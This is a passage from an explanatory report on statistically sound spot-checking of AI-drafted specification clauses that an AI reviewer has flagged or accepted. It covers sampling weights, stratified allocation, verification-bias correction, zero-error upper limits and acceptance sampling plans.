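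Checking only the disagreements saves a great deal of retesting, and the FDA accepts that a trustworthy referee can show which of two tests is right more often, though not by how much. But it can hide nearly all of a new test's misses, even when the two tests are rarely wrong together. In the FDA's example, both tests are wrong in only 7 of 211 agreements, or about 3%, but those 7 include 6 of the 7 cases that the new test missed.

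Some laboratories now retest disputed specimens without correcting the original results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an October 2026 evaluation of a test for respiratory infections, reports 86 conflicts between the new system's results and those of an existing one. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of them and with the existing one in 31. The researchers published these counts but left the original results unchanged.

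Some AI researchers also use discrepant analysis. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-judged up to 100 items per comparison where the dataset's label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. Their joint verdicts became the final labels. If the dataset and both models made the same error on an item, it kept its wrong label and both models were marked correct.

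In their test of AI code reviewers, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels, including those the reviewer agreed with. They revised 11 labels. Eight code changes they had labeled wrong were correct, and three they had labeled correct were wrong. Rechecking just the disputed labels would have found those three only if the reviewer had rejected the code changes.

### Adding a random sample of accepted clauses

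The FDA instead recommends applying the trustworthy test to every disagreement and to a random sample of the agreements. In the running example, the human reviewer would read all 100 flagged clauses and draw the other 100 at random from the 900 accepted ones.

The team then weights each error it finds by the inverse of that clause's inclusion probability, so an error among the flagged clauses counts once and an error in the random sample counts nine times. If the team finds 3 wrong clauses in the random sample, its estimate of the total is

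40 × 1 + 3 × 9 = 67

and its estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity is 40/67, or 60%. Both happen to be exactly right here because the sample contained the average number of errors.

The weights are valid only if the team picks clauses at random. Suppose the team instead picks the 100 accepted clauses that look most suspicious and finds 10 of the 27 errors. Multiplying by nine would give an estimate of 90 errors among the accepted clauses, more than three times the true number.

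A team can check clauses it finds suspicious without biasing the error estimate if it counts them separately from the random sample. For example, it might read 20 suspicious accepted clauses and count each error once. It would then read 80 clauses drawn at random from the other 880 and count each error eleven times, because each sampled clause represents eleven.

People have begun to include samples of agreed cases in AI evaluations. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two doctoral students independently judged 300 test inputs for programs. The list for further review includes the 25 inputs on which they differed and 24 others, a 10% sample of the inputs on which they agreed and that had raised no other concern. A fixed rule picked these 24, so they are as good as a random sample only if the rule is unrelated to errors.

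*How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), an audit of the files that automate software builds, sampled only items on which weaker AI models had disagreed for human review. GPT-5 settled 424 such items, and people then reviewed 79 of them, which reduced their reading by 81%. This is a sensible way to save effort, and it tests how well GPT-5 settles disagreements. But the review could not detect any error on which the weaker models had agreed.

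### Correcting the reviewer's sensitivity

Medical statisticians often use a correction by Begg and Greenes for studies in which only some patients got the definitive test. Applied to clauses, let n₁ be the number of flagged clauses, v₁ the number of those that people checked and w₁ the number they found wrong. Let n₂, v₂ and w₂ be the same counts for accepted clauses. The corrected sensitivity is

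(n₁w₁/v₁) / (n₁w₁/v₁ + n₂w₂/v₂)

With the running example's numbers, this again gives 40 / (40 + 27), or 60%.

The correction can make a large difference. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 500 people who have a scan. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 are ill. The scan is normal for the other 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 are ill. Among the people who have a biopsy, the scan is abnormal for 50 of the 55 who are ill, a sensitivity of 91%. After correction, the sensitivity is 57%.

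Begg and Greenes assume that only the first test's result influenced who got the second. This is often doubtful in medicine, since a patient with a normal scan is more likely to have a biopsy if they have worrying symptoms. A team that chooses at random which clauses to check satisfies the assumption.

Even with random drawing, the whole correction may depend on a handful of errors. If 27 of the 900 accepted clauses are wrong and the team reads 100 at random, luck alone produces the following results.

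| Wrong clauses found among the 100 | Chance of this | Estimated total errors | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 | 100% |
| 1 | 14% | 49 | 82% |
| 2 | 23% | 58 | 69% |
| 3 | 24% | 67 | 60% |
| 4 | 18% | 76 | 53% |
| 5 | 10% | 85 | 47% |
| 6 or more | 7% | 94 or more | 43% or less |

The estimated total is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Finding one error would suggest that the reviewer catches four errors in five, while finding five would suggest that it catches fewer than half. Confidence bounds, discussed later, are a way to report this uncertainty.

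Cronin and Vickers measured the same effect in a simulation of 5,000 people, a tenth of them ill. They set the test's accuracy at about 0.75, meaning that it had about a 75% chance of giving a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. They gave a definitive test to about 10% of the people, favouring those with high scores, and then applied the correction. Over 2,000 runs, the estimates of accuracy averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. That spread covers more than half of the range between guessing (0.5) and perfect accuracy (1).

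Giving the definitive test to 60% of the people narrowed the range to between 0.71 and 0.79, but only because this included more of the cases that the first test had missed. When Cronin and Vickers changed the selection so that it rarely included such cases, the range widened to between 0.55 and 0.82, even though 60% of people still got the definitive test. For a specification, this means that only reading more accepted clauses will steady the estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity, because reading more flagged ones has almost no effect on it.

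This problem occurs in published studies. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases among its 435 participants, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In a heart study that found 32 missed cases, finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the sensitivity of 65% by only about three points. A team with a residual error rate of 3% would have to read more than a thousand accepted clauses to find 32 errors, and the running example has only 900.

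### When disagreement is nearly empty

If two reviewers disagree about only 5 of 1,000 clauses, either the specification has few errors or the reviewers miss the same ones, and we can't tell which from the number of disagreements.

High agreement can partly reflect how rare errors are. The FDA takes its example of 220 people and quadruples the number of healthy ones, without changing how either test performs. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%. But among people who test positive on the existing test, the share who also test positive on the new one falls from 91% to 77%. Similarly, two AI reviewers will agree more often when a better drafting model gives them fewer wrong clauses, even if neither reviewer has become better at recognising them.

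Some checks are designed in a way that makes disagreement impossible. In 35.5% of the AuXSpec problems, Lean derived the executable version of the postcondition directly from the logical one, so the two had to agree whether or not they were right. In the rest, a model reformulated one version as the other. The proof attempts exposed errors in 1% of all problems, a rate of about three in 300, while human review found nine shared misunderstandings in the 300 benchmark problems.

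Asking the same reviewer twice is barely more useful. When Shen and colleagues repeated Opus's reviews, it gave the same verdicts, so a team that spot-checked only changed verdicts would have had none to check.

A larger panel produces more disagreement but still leaves shared errors. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written software specifications, collected nine AI judgments on each of 39,698 questions about whether a specification met some criterion. All nine agreed on 86%, leaving about 5,600 questions in dispute, far more than most teams could read. On a smaller set, two people gave the same answer to 763 questions, and the majority of the AI panel disagreed with them on about 32, or 4%. Those may be errors that most of the panel shared, although the two people could also both be wrong.

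When two reviewers tend to find the same errors, the overlap between their findings gives too low an estimate of the errors that both miss. The share of one reviewer's findings that the other also made measures the other's sensitivity only if their errors are independent. In Song's experiment with planted errors, the two models' findings were correlated. GPT-5.4 caught 35 of the other model's 56 findings, or 62.5%. At that sensitivity, its 64 findings would imply about 102 errors in total, but there were 150.

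More elaborate statistical models can allow for such correlations, but only by assuming something about their strength. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of accuracy. It recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions if nobody can apply a trustworthy test. A team that can read even 100 randomly chosen accepted clauses doesn't need to assume anything about how the reviewers' errors are related.

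## How should checks be weighted towards risky clauses?

In the random sample above, each of the 900 accepted clauses had the same one-in-nine chance of a spot check. A sound estimate requires knowing each clause's chance, but the chances can differ, so the team can check some clauses at a higher rate and correct for it afterwards with the same inverse weights.

The risk of a clause is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm if it is. A clause with a 1% chance of being wrong and a harm of 100 points carries the same risk as one with a 20% chance and a harm of 5 points. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which covers audits of US federal agencies, similarly has auditors consider both "the likelihood and magnitude of potential misstatements".

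### Where the two estimates come from

The best guide to the chance of error is a past audit of the same drafting model and AI reviewer, broken down by clause type. A team without one can read a small pilot sample of each type. It can also have the drafting model rate its confidence in each clause, which takes almost no effort but is much less reliable.

Estimating the harm a faulty clause could cause takes different evidence. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could cause damage and trace each one to the requirements that are supposed to prevent it. Clauses that appear in those traces should get a high harm score. Software can also count how many other clauses, definitions and proofs depend on a clause, since an error in a definition affects everything that relies on it.

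A dependency count is a poor measure of harm on its own. No other clause in a drug pump's specification might refer to the maximum dose, yet the clause that sets it could matter more than all the others. Similarly, GAO says a financial misstatement below the usual threshold can still be serious if, for instance, it turns a loss into income. The harm score should also reflect what later steps will catch, so an error that would make a proof fail should get fewer points than one that would let a wrong program through.

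These scores are rough, but the methods below use only their ratios, so a team has to estimate whether one error is about five times as bad as another, not how much harm each would do. Even this comparison may be hard to make for a general-purpose AI assistant, and no published audit gives error rates by clause type for such a system.

### Proportional and Neyman allocation

Few teams could estimate the risk of 900 clauses one by one. A team can more easily sort them into strata, which are groups it samples at different rates. It checks a random sample of clauses from each stratum and multiplies the share that are wrong by the number of clauses in the stratum. Adding up the results gives an estimate of the total number of wrong clauses.

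Let N be the number of clauses, N_h the number in stratum h, and n the number of checks available. Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the checks by size:

n_h = n × N_h / N

The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017) uses this rule for audits of EU spending. The rule does not account for differences in error rates between strata.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934, takes those differences into account:

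n_h = n × N_h S_h / (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + …)

S_h is the standard deviation of the verdicts within stratum h. When each verdict is either right or wrong, S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the share of wrong clauses. It is largest when half the clauses are wrong and zero when they are all right or all wrong, in which case checking one clause gives the verdict for all of them.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that Neyman and proportional allocation solve the same kind of problem. Suppose each stratum h, with n_h checks, adds a_h/n_h to the uncertainty of the estimate. One more check there then removes about a_h/n_h² of it. The best division makes this reduction equal across strata, since otherwise moving a check would help, so n_h must be proportional to √a_h. The variance of the estimated number of errors has a_h = N_h²S_h², which gives Neyman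 allocation. A worst-case bound that assumes nothing about the error rates has a_h = N_h², which gives proportional allocation.

### The example with two strata

Suppose the 900 accepted clauses consist of 100 input constraints, of which 15 are wrong, and 800 other clauses, of which 12 are wrong. This split is less lopsided than the earlier one, but the total is still 27 wrong clauses. The team can check 100 of the 900. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated error rate and the true 3%, in percentage points.

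| Input constraints checked | Other clauses checked | Errors found on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (proportional) | 89 | 3.0 | 1.65 |
| 27 (Neyman) | 73 | 5.1 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.3 | 1.63 |
| 80 | 20 | 12.3 | 2.46 |
| 100 (pure error-hunting) | 0 | 15.0 | no estimate |

These standard errors leave out the finite-population correction, which adjusts for having read a sizeable part of a small group. Applying it would lower the first two to about 1.56 and 1.37.

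Neyman allocation finds about 70% more errors than proportional allocation, and its estimate of the number of errors is as precise as one from 125 proportional checks. An equal split finds even more errors and is about as precise as proportional allocation. Finding errors and estimating their number therefore hardly conflict until the weighting towards risky clauses goes past an equal split. After that, the estimate suffers because the team learns less and less about the 800 clauses that make up most of the specification.

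Under Neyman allocation, the checking rate rises more slowly than the error rate. Input constraints are ten times as likely to be wrong as the other clauses, but the team checks them at only about three times the rate (27% against 9%). This is because the checking rate is proportional to S_h, which is close to the square root of the error rate when errors are rare, and the square root of ten is about three.

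### Adding harm

If the team wants to estimate the total harm from remaining errors, it multiplies each stratum's term by w_h, the harm of one error there:

n_h = n × N_h w_h S_h / (N₁w₁S₁ + N₂w₂S₂ + …)

If all errors do equal harm, this is the same as Neyman allocation. If a wrong input constraint does five times as much harm as any other error, about 65 of the 100 checks go to input constraints and about 35 to the other clauses. If errors in the other clauses do five times as much harm instead, those clauses get about 93 checks, even though they look safer, and input constraints get about 7.

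A team that only wants to remove as much harm as possible should read the clauses with the highest risk. Input constraints are ten times as likely to be wrong as other clauses, so the team would read another clause instead only if an error there would be more than ten times as harmful.

### Sampling by the dollar

Within a stratum, every clause has the same chance of being checked, although one definition may support forty proofs and another only one. Auditors have the same problem with invoices of different values, and one of their solutions is monetary-unit sampling. They number every cent across the records, select a sample of cents, and audit each record that contains a selected cent, so larger records are more likely to be audited.

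HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for audit software, describes a method that selects individual cents and then the records that contain them. A $1,000 record is therefore four times as likely to be selected as a $250 record. In the page's example, a $5.50 record covers cents 626 to 1,175 and is selected because it contains the selected cent 1,007. The auditor skips the two records before it, for $1.25 and $0.75, because neither contains a selected cent.

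Choosing clauses to check with probability proportional to their risk is a case of sampling with probability proportional to size. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a more general version for batches of ballots, where a batch's "size" is an upper limit on the error in it. In finance, that limit is the reported value of the account.

Harm points can take the place of cents when the team samples clauses. Suppose the 900 accepted clauses have 3,000 points in total and the team has 100 checks. The team starts at a random point, selects every thirtieth point, and reads the clause that contains it. A 3-point clause has a one in ten chance of being read, and any clause with 30 points or more is certain to be read.

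After the checks, the team counts an error in a 3-point clause ten times and an error in a 6-point clause five times, so each stands for 30 points of harm. If the team finds four errors in clauses below 30 points, it estimates 120 points of harm from these smaller clauses, or 4% of the 3,000. It then adds the harm from any errors in the larger clauses, counting each error once because it has read all of those clauses.

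The same sample is much less useful for counting errors, because an error in a 1-point clause would count as 30 errors. A team that wants to estimate both the residual error rate and the harm from one sample has to compromise between the two.

Auditors often examine all of the largest items and sample the rest. In a worked example from the European Commission, 5 of 4,872 funded operations account for 9% of the money, and the auditors examine all five. A team could likewise read every clause whose failure would be intolerable and sample the others.

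*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used simulations to compare sampling transactions by size with sampling them all with equal probability. The large transactions were, on average, ten to a thousand times the size of the small ones. Sampling by size needed fewer audits to reach a given precision. Its advantage was greatest when a few transactions held most of the money, and it shrank when most transactions were large.

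Clauses differ from invoices in two ways. Somebody has to guess a clause's harm score, whereas an invoice has its value printed on it. And a constraint that the drafting model left out has no points, so no draw can select it. As with counting errors, the team needs separate items for completeness, with points based on the harm an omission could do.

### Risk or harm as the size?

Risk seems a more natural "size" to use than harm alone. Shekhar and colleagues show that the ideal probability of drawing an item is proportional to its value times the share of it that is misstated. If the auditor already knew those shares, the estimate would have no sampling error, but the audit would be unnecessary.

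With clauses the team has at best a chance of error. For that situation a formula from Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, is more useful. They start from a model's prediction for every item and check items at a rate proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of the prediction. If the prediction is simply that every accepted clause is right, the expected squared error is p, the chance that the clause is wrong. Including harm makes the best rate proportional to

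harm × √p

This rule assigns different sampling rates to the two clauses at the start of this section, even though they have the same risk. The 100-point clause with a 1% chance of error scores 10, and the 5-point clause with a 20% chance scores about 2.2, so the first needs more than four times the sampling rate. This is because a rare, very harmful error can distort an estimate of total harm far more than a frequent minor one. The two clauses are still equally good candidates when choosing what to fix.

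### An experiment with model confidence

Choi and colleagues tested strata based on a model's own confidence. GPT-5.5 answered 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers sorted the answers into strata by these ratings. They knew all the correct answers, so they could simulate 5,000 audits for each method and compare the estimates with the true accuracy of 80.5%.

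With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points under proportional allocation. Neyman allocation lowered this only to 2.41, even though it used the true error rates, which a real team wouldn't have.

Checking 200 answers drawn at random, without any bands, would give an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation was therefore as precise as about 250 random checks, while equal allocation was only as precise as about 75. Equal allocation did worse because it put many of its checks in bands that held very few answers. An equal split did not lose precision this way in the clause example, because there were only two strata and the smaller one contained more than half of the errors.

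The confidence scores can be inaccurate as long as the bands separate better answers from worse ones. The tested models were often overconfident, by as much as 60 points on average on one image-based benchmark, but their higher-confidence answers were usually right more often. Random checks within each band then measure that band's actual accuracy. Nobody has run the same test on accepted clauses, where errors are much rarer than the 19% in this experiment.

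### Getting the error rates from a pilot

Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the checks are supposed to reveal, so these are usually estimated first from a pilot sample. The European Commission uses 20 items per stratum in its examples, and Choi and colleagues use 10. A pilot with no errors would imply an error rate of zero, so Choi and colleagues add half an error to the count and one to the number of checks. Ten checks without an error therefore give an assumed rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

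In the clause example, a typical pilot of ten checks from each stratum would find one wrong input constraint and no other errors. The remaining 80 checks would then bring the totals to about 23 input constraints and 77 other clauses, close to the ideal 27 and 73. About one time in six, the pilot would find no errors and the strata would look equally risky. The totals would then be about 18 and 82, which is still reasonable because moving a few checks makes little difference near the optimum.

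The pilot complicates the final estimate because its results influenced how many clauses Choi's team read later. The team counts the pilot's findings as they are and uses only the second sample to estimate the errors in the clauses the pilot did not cover.

### When the risk score is wrong

A pilot corrects a bad guess about a stratum, but many teams will set their rates from a risk score without running a pilot. Suppose such a team expects most errors to be in the input constraints, but only 2 of the 27 errors are there.

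| Input constraints and others checked | Standard error if 15 and 12 are wrong | Standard error if 2 and 25 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 89 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| 27 and 73 | 1.48 | 1.83 |
| 50 and 50 | 1.63 | 2.20 |
| 80 and 20 | 2.46 | 3.46 |

A simple random sample has a standard error of 1.71 points whether the guess is right or wrong. The Neyman division lowers that by 0.23 points when the guess is right and raises it by only 0.12 when the guess is wrong. The 80–20 division is worse than random sampling even when the guess is right, and about twice as bad when it is wrong. Pure error-hunting would find 2 errors and miss 25.

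It is easy to weight checks towards the wrong clauses. One of AuXSpec's two reviews found errors only in preconditions and the other found most of them in postconditions, so they would have led to opposite weightings. Weighting checks towards harder problems could also be a mistake, since AuXSpec had a higher error rate on easy ones.

AI severity labels are also weak guides to where the real errors are. In Song's experiment with planted errors, the reviewers labelled each finding Critical, Major or Minor. Models other than the drafting model gave a Critical or Major label to 70.0% of the findings that matched a planted error, but also to 54.7% of those that didn't. Reading only those findings would have raised the share of matches from 28% to 33%, but would have missed 30% of the matches. The drafting model's labels on its own work separated the two groups better (54.5% against 28.2%), but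 reading only its Critical and Major findings would have missed nearly half of the matches.

Some of the unmatched findings may have been real defects that Song had not planted, so these figures may somewhat understate how good the labels are. The labels are also meant to express only how serious an error would be, so a team that uses them as a complete risk score leaves out how likely the error is to exist.

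Stated confidence causes a different problem if a team turns it directly into a sampling rate. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o's confidence on three text-labelling tasks, including the detection of political bias and misinformation. The model was often overconfident, so some items had a tiny chance of being checked. An error found in an item with a 1 in 500 chance of being checked counts as 500 errors. The estimates were often less certain than those from uniform random sampling. This is consistent with the success of the confidence bands, since random checks within a band don't give one overconfident answer its own weight.

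Shekhar's team is more cautious with AI scores. If nobody can guarantee the score's accuracy, they select transactions by size alone. They use the score only to adjust the estimate afterwards, to the extent that it has predicted the audit results so far.

### A minimum rate for every stratum

Reviewers who read only the 100 input constraints find 15 errors but learn nothing about the other 800 clauses. Without further assumptions, the total number of errors could be anywhere from 15 to 815. No weighting can fix this, because each weight is the inverse of a clause's inclusion probability, and those 800 clauses have a probability of zero, which has no inverse.

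GAO uses the pessimistic end of such a range. When its auditors add up the possible misstatement in a set of accounts, they treat any amount they did not test as 100% overstated, even if they skipped it because it was small. The same rule would put the error rate for the clauses at 91%. The rule is harsh, but it provides a sensible test for leaving a stratum unread, which is whether the team could tolerate every clause in it being wrong.

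Reading a very small sample of the other clauses is not much better than reading none. If the team reads 90 input constraints and 10 other clauses, it has about an 86% chance of finding no errors among the ten, and would then estimate a total of about 15 errors. If it finds one, that error counts as 80, and the estimate rises to about 95. The estimate is right on average but almost never close to the true total of 27.

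One protection is to mix the risk-based rates with a uniform rate, as Li and colleagues do. In its simplest form, the inclusion probability of a clause becomes

(1 − ρ) × risk-based probability + ρ × uniform probability

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If a team planned to read only the input constraints and sets ρ to one half, it will check about 56 of them and 44 of the others. Each of the others then has one chance in eighteen of being checked, so no error can count more than eighteen times, however wrong the risk score is.

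Li's team chooses ρ from an initial batch of checked items and allows for mistakes in the estimated errors. When the batch is too small to show whether the risk score works, the method stays close to uniform sampling. In their tests on survey, census and text data, the method was almost never worse than either uniform sampling or sampling by the score alone, and it sometimes beat both by a wide margin. They recommend a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of adding them, because it did best on their survey data. But if the score gives a stratum zero probability, a geometric mixture does too unless the sampling is fully uniform, so a team using it must first give every stratum some chance of being checked.

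## What can be claimed about the clauses nobody read?

A team that checks a random sample of the accepted clauses can estimate how many of the rest are wrong, but with a small sample the estimate can be far off. Before anyone signs off the specification, the team also needs an upper limit, the largest number of errors that is still plausible given what the readers found. Both figures assume, as before, that human verdicts are always right. The correction for readers' mistakes comes later.

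### A sample with no errors

Suppose a share r of the accepted clauses is wrong. One random check then finds nothing with probability 1 − r, and n checks find nothing with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every rate at which a clean sample would have less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications.

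| Clean checks | 95% upper limit on the error rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |

Halving the upper limit a team can claim for the error rate takes about twice as much reading. A team that can check only 100 accepted clauses can't claim an error rate below 1%, even if it finds no errors.

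The 95% means that the method gives a limit below the true error rate for at most one random sample in twenty. It is not the probability that the limit for a particular specification is correct. In the running example, a random sample of 100 accepted clauses has a 4% chance of containing none of the 27 wrong ones. A team that drew such a sample would report a limit of 2.95%, although the true rate is 3%.

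It is therefore wrong to say that the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 2.95%. To say that, the team must first state its prior, meaning what it believed about the rate before reading anything. Two common priors meant to express ignorance give limits of 2.9% and 1.9% for the same 100 clean checks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such conflicts as a reason to put real information into the prior. For a specification, that information could come from an earlier audit of the same drafting model.

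The formula also has conditions that are easy to break. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) derives it for false alarms by AI-text detectors and notes that the team must fix the number of checks in advance. A team that keeps reading until the figures look good needs a sequential method instead.

The clauses must stay fixed too. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study how much filters wrongly leave out when they select documents for people to review. They point out that once a team has used its audit results to improve the filter, it can't use those results to certify the improved version. Likewise, a team can't use spot-check results to certify a specification that the drafting model has rewritten in response to them.

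### A sample with errors

If the readers find k errors, the upper limit becomes the highest error rate at which there is still a 5% chance of finding k or fewer. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit. It is described as exact because it is calculated from binomial probabilities rather than an approximation to them, so it falls below the true error rate at most 5% of the time. It is often a little higher than necessary.

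The team can set slightly tighter limits because the 900 accepted clauses are a finite group. Each clause it reads leaves one fewer that could contain an undetected error, and the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, accounts for this. These are the limits for 100 checks.

| Errors found in 100 checks | Estimated errors among the 900 | Upper limit on the rate, ignoring group size | Upper limit on errors among the 900 |
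|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.95% | 25 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.66% | 40 |
| 2 | 18 | 6.16% | 53 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.57% | 65 |

Three errors is the average result in the running example, and even then the team could claim only that at most 65 of the accepted clauses are wrong. The exact two-sided interval for the error rate, again ignoring group size, is 0.6% to 8.5%.

Accounting for the finite number of clauses lowers the limit only slightly here, from 26 erroneous clauses (2.95% of 900, rounded down) to 25. With 200 clean checks, the limit falls from 13 errors to 11. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, people read 300 of 70,000 excluded sentences, and the same adjustment lowers the limit only from 855 possible misses to 853, at 97.5% confidence. The limit on the error rate depends mainly on the number of checks, and the share of the specification they cover makes little difference until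 it is large.

These limits also restrict what can be claimed about the AI reviewer's sensitivity. In the running example, it flagged 40 wrong clauses, so if at most 65 accepted clauses are wrong, it caught at least 40 of 105 errors, or 38%. Even a sample with no errors would only show that it caught at least 40 of 65 errors, or 62%.

Dividing the checks unevenly between strata makes the limit worse. The simplest method for two strata is to add their 97.5% limits, which gives a total that holds with at least 95% confidence. If the team reads 27 of the 100 input constraints and 73 of the 800 other clauses and finds no errors, the limits are 11 and 37. Their total is 48, compared with 25 for a simple random sample of the same size. More refined ways of combining strata can narrow the gap. But a division that improves the estimate can still worsen the limit, so a team should decide which one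 it wants to improve before it draws the sample.

Making many claims at once also requires more checks. If a team states a separate 95% confidence limit for each of ten strata, there is a good chance that at least one is false. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the team can raise the confidence of each to 99.5%. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's figures, a limit of 1% then requires 528 clean checks per stratum instead of 299.

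### Accepting or rejecting the whole specification

Often the team needs the error rate only to make a decision. Factories have had a method for this since the 1920s. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how a buyer can judge a batch of goods from a sample with as little inspection as possible. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military applied such methods to bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

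An acceptance plan has two numbers, the sample size and the number of defects allowed in the sample. If the inspectors find more than that, the batch fails. Any such plan can go wrong in two ways:

- The consumer's risk is the chance that a batch at the limit of what the buyer will tolerate passes anyway.
- The producer's risk is the chance that a batch of the usual, good quality fails.

*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives an example for batches of 1,000. The buyer tolerates at most 3% defective items, and the factory normally produces 0.45%. Each plan below has a consumer's risk of 10%.

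| Pieces sampled | Defects allowed | Producer's risk | Average pieces inspected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The last column includes the work that follows a failure, because Dodge and Romig have inspectors check the rest of each failed batch. Allowing no defects causes the most work because it fails more than a quarter of the good batches, although it looks like the strictest and least laborious rule. The plan with 170 pieces and two permitted defects needs the least inspection overall.

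The team in the running example has 100 checks for its 900 accepted clauses. With a 3% tolerance and a 10% consumer's risk, 100 checks are enough only for the plan that allows no errors. Under that plan, the team reads 75 clauses and would pass its specification, which has 27 errors, about 9% of the time. But the plan would fail a much better specification, with 4 wrong clauses, about 29% of the time. With 100 checks, the team can't get this much protection against bad specifications without rejecting many good ones.

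For a steady stream of batches, Dodge and Romig also calculate a ceiling on the average share of defects that remain after inspection. Under the 170-piece plan, it is about 0.7%, regardless of the quality of the incoming batches. Poor batches usually fail and are then inspected in full, which removes their defects, while good batches had few to begin with, so the average is highest when incoming quality is between the two. This ceiling might appeal to a company that puts many specifications through the same process, but it holds only if people read every failed specification in full, which a team that can read only 200 clauses out of 1,000 can't do.

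Dodge and Romig define a batch as pieces made under essentially the same conditions, and they advise against mixing batches that are likely to differ. If two models each wrote half of a specification, the team should judge the halves separately.

### How much a pass is worth

The team can't tell from either risk how likely a specification that passed is to be free of errors. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate this probability for AI-written texts such as summaries and catalogue descriptions, where a reviewer has time to check only some of the claims. They call it the predictive value of pass.

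In their model, a text of n claims is either entirely correct or contains f errors. Before the check, the probability that it is correct is p. The reviewer checks b claims at random, and the text passes if all of them are right. A correct text always passes. A text with errors passes with probability

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a text which passed is correct:

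value of a pass = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

In a text of 10 claims with 2 possible errors, 5 checks and p = 0.5, 56 of the 252 ways to choose the 5 claims avoid both errors, so q is 22% and the value of a pass is 0.82. If the text grows to 80 claims while the errors and the checks stay the same, q rises to 88% and the value of a pass falls to 0.53. The reviewer has then learned almost nothing from the check, since the probability was 0.5 to begin with. The share of texts that pass also rises from 61% to 94%, so someone who watches only the pass rate would think quality was improving.

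Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures by assembling thousands of artificial texts from claims already labelled true or false. Because the simulation samples at random and checks against the correct labels, it mostly confirms the arithmetic. It doesn't show how errors are distributed in real AI-written documents.

When errors are few, the chance of finding one depends on the share of the text that the reviewer reads, b/n. Each error escapes with a probability of roughly 1 − b/n, and the text passes only if all f errors escape. Keeping that probability constant requires a constant b/n, so a text twice as long needs twice as many checks. With two possible errors, a value of 0.8 requires 5 checks for 10 claims and 40 for 80, while a value of 0.9 requires 7 and 53.

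This is consistent with the rule of three, which doesn't depend on the specification's length, because that rule limits only the error *rate*. A hundred clean checks limit the rate to 2.95%, which allows up to 26 errors in 900 clauses and 265 in 9,000. If the number of errors grows with the text, a fixed number of checks keeps most of its value. Bańka and Chudziak found that when one claim in five was wrong at every length, the value of a pass fell only from 0.82 to 0.76 between 10 and 80 claims.

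Suppose a specification of 900 accepted clauses is equally likely to contain no errors or exactly two. Checking 100 clauses and finding no errors would raise the probability that it is flawless from 50% to only 56%. Reaching 90% would take 600 clean checks.

The starting value of 0.5 is also generous. If each clause had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 900 were right would be about one in 8,000. For most long specifications, sampling can't justify the claim that there are no errors, so the team should instead claim an upper limit on the number of errors.

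### When errors share a cause

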